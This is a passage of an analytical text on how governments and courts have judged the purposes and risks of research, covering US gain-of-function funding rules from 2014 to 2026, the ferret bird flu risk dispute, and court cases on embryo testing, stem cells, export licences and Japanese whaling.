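In 2014 government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the argument that the best laboratories could handle anything safely. The Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists, called for curbs on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly measured the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its unpredictable results made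 risks and benefits hard to calculate.

On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for projects on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" making one of these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Tests on natural viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. The government also asked scientists with existing or private funding to pause such work voluntarily.

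The pause's wording combines a foreseeable-outcome test with a short list of viruses. An early summary by the Congressional Research Service instead described the pause as covering projects in which "the intent of the research" was to enhance a virus. That much narrower rule would have covered the bird flu experiments but not a vaccine project likely to strengthen a virus as a side effect.

Some researchers objected that nobody can reasonably anticipate the properties of a new pathogen, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent harm has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have started. This is right, although there should also be a rule for stopping experiments that produce surprises.

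The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the pause initially affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives figures of 21 and 10, from NIH's director, Francis Collins. Both counts leave 11 frozen. An agency head could exempt research by finding it "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". This made a project's purpose relevant again, because research with a foreseeable danger could proceed if the reason for it was good enough.

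The government expected to have a new policy in less than a year. It took more than three.

### Two estimates 40 million times apart

During the pause, scientists argued about how likely the bird flu experiments were to start a pandemic. In December 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby made the case against the work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads. The following month, Fouchier used the same method with different numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

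| Estimate for one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker is infected | About 0.2% | Below one in a million |
| Chance that the infection spreads to others | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance per year of both | About one in 10,000 to one in 800 | Below one in 33 billion |

Fouchier's final figure implies less than one such event in a period more than twice the age of the universe. The critics assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Multiplying all their inputs gives an average of very roughly 2,000 to 2 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. This average reflects a very rare catastrophe, with no deaths in almost all years.

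The critics' estimate and Fouchier's differ by a factor of about 40 million. Their different figures for the chance of infection account for a factor of about 2,000, although both sides started from the same American records for 2004 to 2010. The critics divided four infections in high-containment laboratories by 2,044 laboratory-years. Fouchier noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counted worker-years instead, which gave a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's extra precautions, which included airtight cabinets and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs, and multiplied it by ten, the number of people who had access.

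The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the chance of spread. Fouchier divided the critics' range by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called Fouchier's factor of ten for extra precautions arbitrary. Fouchier had conceded that its true size was unknown. They also called his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and thought that drugs and vaccines would cut infectiousness by a factor of five to eight at best, rather than 100. They argued that the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years proved little, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% they had used. Records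 from one group of government laboratories implied a risk of about 1% per full-time worker per year, nearly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

The best argument from Fouchier's critics is that safeguards can fail together. Fouchier multiplied the benefits of drugs and quarantine as if they were independent, but both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the chance of spread by a factor of ten at most, however well they work in the other nine cases. A laboratory's airtight cabinets also protect no one if staff send out a live sample they believe is harmless, as American government scientists had recently done.

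Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and the critics agreed that risk assessors should give some credit for extra precautions. The critics' figure is probably too high for his laboratory, but his own is much harder to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes. He also had an interest in the answer because he wanted to restart the work.

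The dispute over whether ferret results apply to people also affected the benefits of the experiments. If a virus that spreads between ferrets often fails to spread between people, the experiment is safer but its warnings are less reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who relied on the results would target the wrong strain three times out of four.

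### The Gryphon assessment

NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that Gryphon measured how risk changed when scientists worked with an altered pathogen instead of a natural one. Gryphon did not produce a firm estimate of the total risk, which Fouchier and his critics disagreed about.

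The firm had too little data on how often accidents happen. A draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) describes the difficulty this caused. A tenfold increase would raise a yearly risk of one in a billion to only one in 100 million, but it would raise a yearly risk of one in 1,000 to one in 100.

The result also depended on which natural virus the altered strains were compared with. For pandemic flu, the firm used the 1918 virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and found no alteration that greatly increased the risk. The board noted that the same experiments could have looked much riskier if the firm had used a milder strain for comparison.

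The assessment was still useful for ranking experiments. Making bird flu more transmissible in mammals would probably make an outbreak more likely and its global effects worse, while growing weakened vaccine strains more efficiently raised little concern. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. A regulator can use such a ranking to decide which projects to review first, but not to determine whether the riskiest project is safe enough to fund.

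### The 2017 framework and its exemptions

The White House published guidance based on the board's advice in January 2017. HHS put it into effect on December 19, and NIH lifted the funding pause the same day. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applies to proposals that are "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen has to meet three conditions:

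- it is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people;
- it is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death;
- it results from an increase in a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both.

The framework doesn't list specific pathogens, so it can cover one that nobody has studied. It can also apply when the starting organism is mild or harmless to people, because only the expected product counts. But the first two conditions are strict enough that a project to make a lethal virus somewhat more contagious would not need departmental review if the virus still seemed unlikely to spread widely.

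Under the framework, the agency that wants to fund a project decides whether to refer it to a departmental panel, which applies eight criteria. For example, the pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, the possible benefits must justify the risks, and there must be no safer method that is equally effective. The panel can recommend approval, rejection or changes to the experiment. Epstein thinks the wording may let officials trade the criteria against each other, but the framework also states that the panel will recommend against any project that does not meet every criterion.

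Lipsitch told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that the requirement to use a safer method where one exists has a weakness. If scientists ask whether one particular wild strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the project will always meet the requirement, even though the answer may be of little use. Applicants can therefore meet it by asking a narrow question. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had proposed a stricter comparison, in which scientists would have to show that safer research could not provide the same humanitarian benefits.

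The framework does not cover natural pathogens, however dangerous, unless someone enhances them. It also exempts pathogens that scientists modify in the course of two kinds of work:

- surveillance, including sampling and sequencing;
- developing and producing vaccines, such as making strains that grow quickly.

The government exempted these activities from extra review. The NSABB had listed them only as examples of work that would usually not need it, and had recommended that reviewers examine any study likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

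There were good reasons to protect both activities. Sequencing a virus does not change it, and manufacturers need fast-growing strains to make flu vaccine on time. A long review during an outbreak could lead to deaths. But "surveillance" and "developing vaccines" partly describe why people do the work, and the bird flu teams had also justified their experiments as an aid to surveillance. Inglesby warned that a new strain is no less dangerous when surveillance is the rationale for making it.

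Under the 2017 text, an agency could classify a project as vaccine development, which was also the aim of the mousepox work, and never send it to the panel. A narrower exemption could have covered sequencing and the standard methods of making vaccine strains, while requiring review of any work likely to produce a pandemic pathogen.

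## Courts decide what counts as a research purpose, 2010 to 2015

If a rule exempts vaccine development, someone has to decide whether a project qualifies. Funding agencies usually decide this in private, but between 2010 and 2015 four disputes about the purpose or limits of research reached judges, who had to publish their reasons. The disputes concerned embryo tests in Berlin, stem cell grants in the United States, Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper and a Japanese whale hunt in the Antarctic.

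### Pregnancy on one condition

In 2005 a couple asked a Berlin gynaecologist for IVF. One of them carried a rearranged chromosome, so a pregnancy was likely to end in miscarriage, stillbirth or the baby's death within days. The doctor fertilised the woman's eggs, took cells from three embryos on the fifth day and examined their chromosomes. Two embryos were abnormal. He transferred the third to the woman's womb and left the others to die.

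He had doubted that this was legal, and a law professor had advised him to report himself. He did so in January 2006 to obtain a test ruling, according to a Bundestag briefing. Prosecutors dropped the case because they thought that if he had broken the law, he could not have known it. He then treated two more couples in the same way, and this time the case went to court. Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2010) reports that one Berlin court saw a violation, but another later acquitted him. By then he had tested eight embryos, transferred four and let four die. One patient had given birth to a healthy girl.

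Under Germany's Embryo Protection Act, prosecutors could charge the doctor with fertilising eggs for a purpose other than pregnancy, or with using embryos for a purpose other than their preservation. For the first charge, they could argue that he had fertilised the eggs to test them, since he would decide about a pregnancy only after seeing the results.

Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, upheld the acquittal on July 6, 2010. *BGH 5 StR 386/09* (2010) explains that a person can intend something and still make it depend on a condition. The doctor wanted a pregnancy, provided the embryo was healthy. The test was only an intermediate aim, because he did it only because he was trying to start a pregnancy. The judges pointed out that pregnancy did not have to be his sole purpose, since otherwise a doctor who also wanted to earn a fee would be a criminal.

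Pregnancy had to be the guiding aim, and even that would not always be enough. The judges said that a doctor who tested embryos to choose a child's sex, or who set out to create embryos with a particular immune type, would normally still be guilty. A laboratory can look for a fatal chromosome fault or a Y chromosome in the same cell, so the legality of the test depends on what the doctor is looking for.

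The Act did not state this distinction explicitly. The judges inferred it from a clause that lets doctors select sperm to avoid a serious sex-linked disease. They reasoned that a parliament willing to let parents avoid that risk would not have banned this test, which was still being developed abroad when the Act passed. On the second charge, they read "use" narrowly, because a broad reading would make it a crime to check an embryo for damage under a microscope. They also held that the doctor could not have transferred the abnormal embryos against his patients' wishes.

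Many people had read the Act differently. The Bundestag bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Verbot der Präimplantationsdiagnostik* stated that most doctors and lawyers had thought such testing was a crime and that parliament had meant it to be. A rival bill noted that a parliamentary commission and the National Ethics Council had also believed it was banned. The judges' guess about what an earlier parliament would have wanted was therefore open to challenge, and they themselves said clear legislation would be desirable.

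In July 2011 the Bundestag voted 326 to 260 to ban testing embryos before transfer, except where the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or to detect damage that would probably cause a stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics committee must approve each case, and only licensed centres may do the testing. The law bans a technique, so the doctor's reasons matter only if they fall under an exception. A committee now checks those reasons before the test, whereas the Berlin doctor had to wait more than four years for judges to examine his.

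### Where one project ends

The second part of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment bars federal money for "research in which" human embryos "are destroyed", whatever the research is for. Even with a rule like this, based on effects, someone has to decide how much activity counts as one piece of research.

Scientists destroy one embryo to start a line of embryonic stem cells. The cells keep dividing, so hundreds of projects can use them, perhaps many years later. In 2009 NIH issued guidelines that allowed it to fund such projects if the cells came from spare IVF embryos whose donors had consented and had not been paid. James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who studied adult stem cells and competed for the same grants, sued. They argued that every project using the cells was research in which an embryo was destroyed.

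In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth agreed that the plaintiffs would probably win and ordered NIH to stop the funding. Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet* (2012) recounts that the order came without warning and that an appeals court suspended it after a few weeks of uncertainty. According to Courthouse News, taxpayers had already invested in 24 research projects.

In April 2011, the D.C. Circuit cancelled the order by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg stressed that Congress had used the present tense, "are" rather than "were", and had written "in which" rather than "for which". He thought the text was ambiguous because "research" could mean either a single project or an extended process. Under the doctrine of the time, judges had to accept any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous law. He wrote that NIH's interpretation was reasonable, since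 the alternative treated one act of destruction as if it happened again whenever a scientist used a cell from the line. Congress had also renewed the clause every year, knowing since 2001 that NIH was funding such work.

Judge Karen Henderson accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She argued that research is a systematic inquiry made up of successive steps, and that extracting the cells is the first. Nothing in the record suggested that anyone extracted the cells except to study them. She also thought the present tense settled little, since a law that lets the Navy replace a medal that "is stolen, lost, or destroyed" covers a medal that is already gone.

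Henderson was persuasive about why scientists extract the cells, but her reading has no clear limit, because a project's legal status would depend on the history of its materials, however old. The majority's reading is too narrow, because it lets scientists divide the work so that one team destroys embryos with private money and another studies the cells with a federal grant. The majority left open what would happen if the same scientist did both. Committees that review embryo models one protocol at a time face a similar problem.

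Sherley and Deisher also argued that grants increased demand for stem cells and so put more embryos at risk. Accepting this argument would have extended the rule to effects outside the laboratory. The court did not decide the point in 2011, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the remaining claims in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. In 2024 the Supreme Court abolished the doctrine that had required judges to defer to the agency. A court interpreting a similar clause for the first time today would have to choose the best reading itself, and Ginsburg's finding of ambiguity would no longer be enough for the agency to win.

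### A practical goal

In the Dutch dispute, judges had to decide whether the EU's export exemption for basic research covered the bird flu experiments. Fouchier wanted to publish in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government explained in a letter to parliament that he first needed an export licence because his manuscript contained detailed information about making a listed microbe. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a paper to an international journal.

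Fouchier applied under protest on April 24, 2012, and received the licence three days later. He then went to court to establish that he had never needed it. Charatsis sets out Fouchier's two main arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. The first was that the project was basic research, because its aim was to find the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The second was that the project relied on public information, since scientists had published the methods from 2000 onwards and had already identified the mutations in earlier pandemic viruses.

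The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that the work went beyond basic research because making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal".

Fouchier had several aims, each serving the next. Finding the mutations that let the virus spread sounds like basic research, but making the virus and helping health officials both sound practical. The German judges had also faced a series of linked aims, and they treated the embryo test as part of the effort to start a pregnancy. The Haarlem judges focused on the immediate product. Both approaches are defensible, but a scientist can't know in advance which aim a court will choose.

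Fouchier's inconsistent descriptions of his work did not help his case. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* interviews Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code. He recalled that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Van der Bruggen also doubted that purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, since researchers think about applications from the start.

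In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so winning could not improve his position. The appeals court held that wanting a precedent was not a sufficient reason to sue, and that the Haarlem court should never have heard the case.

The question therefore remained open, and the appeal ruling made it hard for anyone to get an answer, because a scientist who obtains a licence no longer has grounds to sue. A scientist who refuses to apply, or whose application fails, can go to court but may have to hold back the paper for years. Van der Bruggen thought scientists would in practice keep asking for licences.

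He had been among the experts who wanted a permanent commission to advise scientists from the funding stage onwards, partly because results can differ from expectations. The government declined in October 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise. Enemark instead criticises the fact that officials could only allow full publication or forbid it, and he proposes a licence to share sensitive findings with selected recipients.

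### Killing whales for research

The most developed method for testing a research purpose comes from a whaling case. Under the 1946 whaling convention, governments have set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero since the mid-1980s. But Article VIII lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began an Antarctic research hunt in 1987 and replaced it in 2005 with a larger one, JARPA II. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not genuine science.

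In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided on March 31, 2014, the International Court of Justice examined the treaty's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two parts. The judges declined to define "scientific research" or to adopt four criteria that Australia proposed, but they accepted that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, involved activities that could broadly be called research. They still had to decide whether Japan was killing the whales "for purposes of" research, because a programme can collect real data and still kill far more animals than the data require.

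To decide this, the judges considered whether the programme's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". They called the test objective and treated the intentions of individual officials as irrelevant. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told parliament that the hunt was needed for a stable supply of minke meat, which is prized as sashimi, but a remark like that could not decide the case. The sale of the meat could not decide it either, since the treaty expects permit holders to process the whales they kill. But Japan could not raise money by killing more whales than its research needed.

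The most useful evidence was a comparison between Japan's targets and its catches over the programme's first eight seasons.

| Species | Yearly target in the full programme | Killed in eight seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, give or take 10% | About 3,600 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

Japan had set a minke whale target for JARPA II that was roughly double the earlier programme's 400, although the two programmes had similar aims. It had also started JARPA II before the final review of the earlier programme, so it could not have based the increase on that review.

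The targets were also inconsistent with each other. Japan based the fin and humpback figures on a 12-year study and the minke figure on a six-year one. A shorter study needs more whales each year to detect the same change, so this raised the minke target. One of the programme's aims was to study competition between the species, but Japan did not explain how different study periods suited that aim. The fin and humpback samples were too small to give statistically useful answers to at least one central question.

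Japan blamed part of the shortfall in its catches on sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and it had suspended the humpback hunt for diplomatic reasons. But it kept its aims and targets while maintaining that the smaller catches could still produce useful science, which suggested to the judges that the targets were higher than necessary. After eight seasons, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on the programme's whales, and these used data from nine animals.

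The judges accepted killing whales in principle, because researchers could not get some of the data in any other way. But they expected Japan to have studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing, and found no evidence that it had. By 12 votes to 4, they held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, objected that the whaling commission's scientific committee, not a court, should evaluate the design of a research plan. He also thought the majority contradicted itself by calling the activities scientific research and then finding that the permits were not for that purpose. The first objection has some force, since judges are poorly placed to choose sample sizes. The second is weaker, because a program can involve real research and still kill more animals than the research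 requires. If a laboratory needs ten mice for an experiment and kills a thousand, the experiment does not explain the other 990 deaths.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* summarised the ruling as a finding that Japan had not "genuinely conducted" the programme for research. The majority had tried to avoid judging anyone's sincerity, but this summary shows how easily a finding about the programme's design can sound like an accusation of bad faith. Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, argued that the court should have presumed good faith and left more of the assessment to scientists.

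Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt. In October 2015 it withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living resources of the sea. That December it began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, although an expert panel convened by the whaling commission had found that Japan's proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. The target was much lower than before, but Australia could no longer bring the same kind of case against Japan. Japan left the convention in June 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

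### Pretexts and honest dangers

The whaling case offers a practical way to test a research purpose without guessing at anyone's motives, provided there is a written plan. The convention required Japan to send its plan to the scientific committee before issuing permits, and Japan had done so. The judges could therefore compare what Japan did with the aims and numbers it had already stated. Without such a record, a scientist can describe a project as basic research to one official and as disease prevention to another.

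The researcher still writes the plan and holds most of the evidence, so the judges in The Hague counted missing explanations against Japan. Owada's appeal to good faith is a serious objection, but it is weaker when a government is claiming an exemption from a ban. Japan chose the sample sizes and was in the best position to explain them. The Berlin doctor, by contrast, faced a criminal conviction, and a defendant should not go to prison because his records are incomplete.

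The delay in court rulings is harder to fix. The International Court of Justice ruled after thousands of whales had died. Fouchier's paper had been public for three years when the Amsterdam court declined to decide whether he had needed a licence. If an experiment can produce something that spreads, a ruling several years later can't undo the result, though it may establish who was at fault.

A sound design also doesn't make a project safe. A check of whether a project's design suits its aim would probably have cleared both the bird flu experiments and the mousepox project, because their designs did. Such a check catches people who misuse the word "research", but it does little to assess what honest research might produce.

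Reviewers could at least make the check earlier, by asking before they approve a project why it needs so many animals or so much of a germ. They would still need to ask separately what else the experiment might create.

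## Pathogen rules in practice and the US funding ban, 2017 to 2026

The framework that took effect in December 2017 required American health officials to forecast whether a proposed experiment would create a pandemic pathogen, whereas judges review what researchers have already planned and done. Officials rarely concluded that an experiment would create one. In July 2026 the White House replaced that framework and its successors with a ban on federal funding for a much wider class of research.

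### Four referrals

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts four projects that NIH sent to the departmental panel between 2018 and July 2025 (*High Risk Research*, 2026). Scientists changed or dropped parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and the department did not fund the fourth. This conflicts with Britschgi's claim in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) that the panel let almost all its projects proceed without modification.

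Four is few compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects that NIH supported each year on agents covered by the separate dual-use rules, but most of that work had no real prospect of creating a pandemic pathogen. NIH's infectious disease institute also let applicants remove the risky part of a proposal instead of going to the panel, and the total leaves those proposals out. The count could therefore be low because scientists were cautious or because risky work was not being referred. Outsiders could not tell which, because agencies reported many details of their risk reviews only to other federal officials.

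In January 2023 GAO criticised the phrase used to decide referrals, "reasonably anticipated", because HHS had not defined how likely a dangerous result had to be. One official could refer any project with at least a 5% chance of a dangerous result, while another referred only those where such a result was more likely than not. A project with a 20% chance would then be reviewed only if the first official handled it, and both officials could claim to have followed the rule. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's call for standard terms, and had not adopted them by December 2025.

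The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, made a similar complaint in its 2023 report. It also wanted to drop the requirement that a pathogen be highly virulent and to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explain that the pandemic made the virulence requirement look unwise, because COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects but spread so easily that it devastated the world anyway.

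### The EcoHealth stopping rule

Officials who expect research to produce nothing dangerous can still add a stopping rule in case they are wrong. NIH did this in a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2016, during the funding pause, NIH staff questioned whether it covered EcoHealth's plan to make hybrid coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that its starting virus had never been known to infect people, and it offered a safeguard. NIH accepted the argument and wrote the safeguard into the grant, requiring the scientists to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus and to send NIH the data. NIH later decided that the work did not need review under the 2017 framework either, because nobody reasonably anticipated that it would create an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

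Such decisions could be quite informal. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, obtained the committee's emails. Its *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes a member who thought a plan involving a SARS gene should be acceptable "if this is just one gene".

In one of EcoHealth's experiments, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. Early samples from their lungs contained far more than ten times as much viral genetic material, although the gap closed within days. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. EcoHealth answered that it had described the experiment in an April 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had objected. It also argued that the amount of genetic material does not measure viral growth, since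 some of it comes from virus particles that cannot infect anything.

EcoHealth was right that the condition gave a number, ten, without specifying what the scientists should count or when. HHS's inspector general found in January 2023 that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. But the condition was meant to catch unexpected results, and it could not do that if the scientists resolved every doubt in their own favour before alerting anyone. A routine progress report is a poor substitute for immediate notice. EcoHealth's next report, due in 2019, arrived almost two years late, and NIH never obtained the original laboratory records from Wuhan.

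In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.

### The Boston University hybrid

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the original 2020 strain of the COVID-19 virus and the milder Omicron variant. In a type of mouse unusually vulnerable to the disease, the original strain killed every infected animal, the hybrid killed 80% and Omicron killed none. Newspapers reported that the university had made a deadlier virus, and the university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain.

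Each description was accurate for one of the two parents. The hybrid was deadlier than Omicron and less deadly than the original strain.

Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's infectious disease institute, told the news site STAT that the agency would have wanted to discuss the experiment beforehand, to decide whether it needed departmental review. The university said it had not told NIH because it had paid for the work itself, with federal grants supporting only some of the tools. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* notes that some experiments without federal funding fell outside the rules. The university's other reason was that no gain of function had occurred, and that the team would have stopped and reported it if one had.

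That second reason could not settle the matter, because the framework depended on what people should have anticipated before the experiment, not on how the mice fared afterwards. A reviewer who compared the hybrid with Omicron had good reason to expect a deadlier virus, since the other parent was known to be deadlier, while one who compared it with the original strain had little reason to expect an increase. A foreseeable-outcome test for modified organisms needs to specify which organism is the baseline, and the framework did not. The consultants who assessed flu research in 2016 had run into the same difficulty.

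### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a replacement that merged the dual-use rules with the pandemic framework and finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met the definition if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

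The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, long a critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about individual projects. Funding agencies also still decided which projects needed the stricter review.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and suspended funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. NIH's definition in June covered research that might cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, according to the University of Maine's *New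 NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using any pathogens.

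People who wanted a stricter rule also objected. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Britschgi that the list left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. He blamed NIH's virology staff, who he thought had nullified the order by not reporting the work they oversaw. He may be right, but separate offices applying a vague definition could have produced much the same list without any defiance. If both sets of critics are right, NIH stopped a good deal of fairly safe research while much of the work that had prompted the order continued.

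### Aim, result and risk in one definition

The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for projects involving a biological agent, such as a germ or toxin, if the project "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also cause serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

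- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

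The three verbs set a purpose test, a measured-result test and a foreseeable-outcome test, and research that meets any one of them is covered. "Seeks" refers to what the experiment is meant to produce, so an experiment meant to make a virus more transmissible is covered even if the scientist hopes it will lead to a vaccine. "Achieves" covers unexpected results. Four earlier projects show how much combining the tests adds.

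| Project | Sought a listed outcome | Achieved one | Substantial risk beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox vaccine, 2001 | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Bird flu in ferrets, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EcoHealth hybrids | No, by its account | Probably | NIH thought not |
| Boston University hybrid, 2022 | No, by its account | Yes compared with Omicron | Depends on the baseline |

A test based purely on stated aims would have covered only the bird flu experiments. The new definition would probably cover the other three as well, though in some cases only once the dangerous organism existed. It still gives no baseline for comparing a hybrid with its parents.

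The policy covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, with no list of specific agents. UCLA (2026) tells its scientists that the policy applies to all biological agents. It would cover mousepox, which fell outside the 2012 policy because it was not on that policy's list. It also appears to cover a mould that spoils bread.

The policy therefore relies mainly on the condition about harm to society to exclude harmless research. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as a substantially bad effect on a critical area or system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Changing the hosts of a bread mould would normally fall far short of this.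 Published information can also count as the source of harm, so the mousepox paper might qualify because of what it suggested about smallpox.

But it is enough that the research "could" have such effects, and the policy doesn't say how likely they must be. For example, an experiment that makes the tuberculosis bacterium resist a useful drug fits the third outcome, and the resistant strain could in principle escape, spread and burden hospitals. A reviewer needs to know whether that is likely enough to matter.

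### Two tiers without a clear border

A second tier below the ban, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could cause the same kind of harm.

| Tier | Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | "Substantial risk", or the project seeks or achieves it | Banned |
| Potentially dangerous | "Could potentially result" | Allowed after independent review |
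| Other research | Neither | Allowed, with a signed statement by the scientist |

The definitions do not cover "substantial risk" or "could potentially result", so they do not distinguish the two. They do define "has the potential", using the 2024 policy's wording about a non-trivial likelihood, but neither test uses that phrase. It appears mostly in the duties of scientists and institutions. One of those duties involves two levels of possibility, because it applies when research "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research.

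If specialists estimate a 10% chance of a listed outcome, the risk is clearly more than trivial, so the project probably belongs at least in the second tier. If a reviewer also considers 10% substantial, the government cannot fund the project. With a possible pandemic at stake, many people would call a 10% risk substantial, and some would say the same of 1%. The policy would be easier to apply if agencies gave worked examples or tied the likelihood needed for a ban to the size of the possible harm.

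For a project in the second tier, the scientist and a committee of at least five specialists at the institution analyse the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous research. A single independent body serving all the funding agencies then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, to make sure it does not belong in the banned tier, and makes a recommendation. The body has no stated power to approve a banned project on the grounds that its benefits are large. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names.

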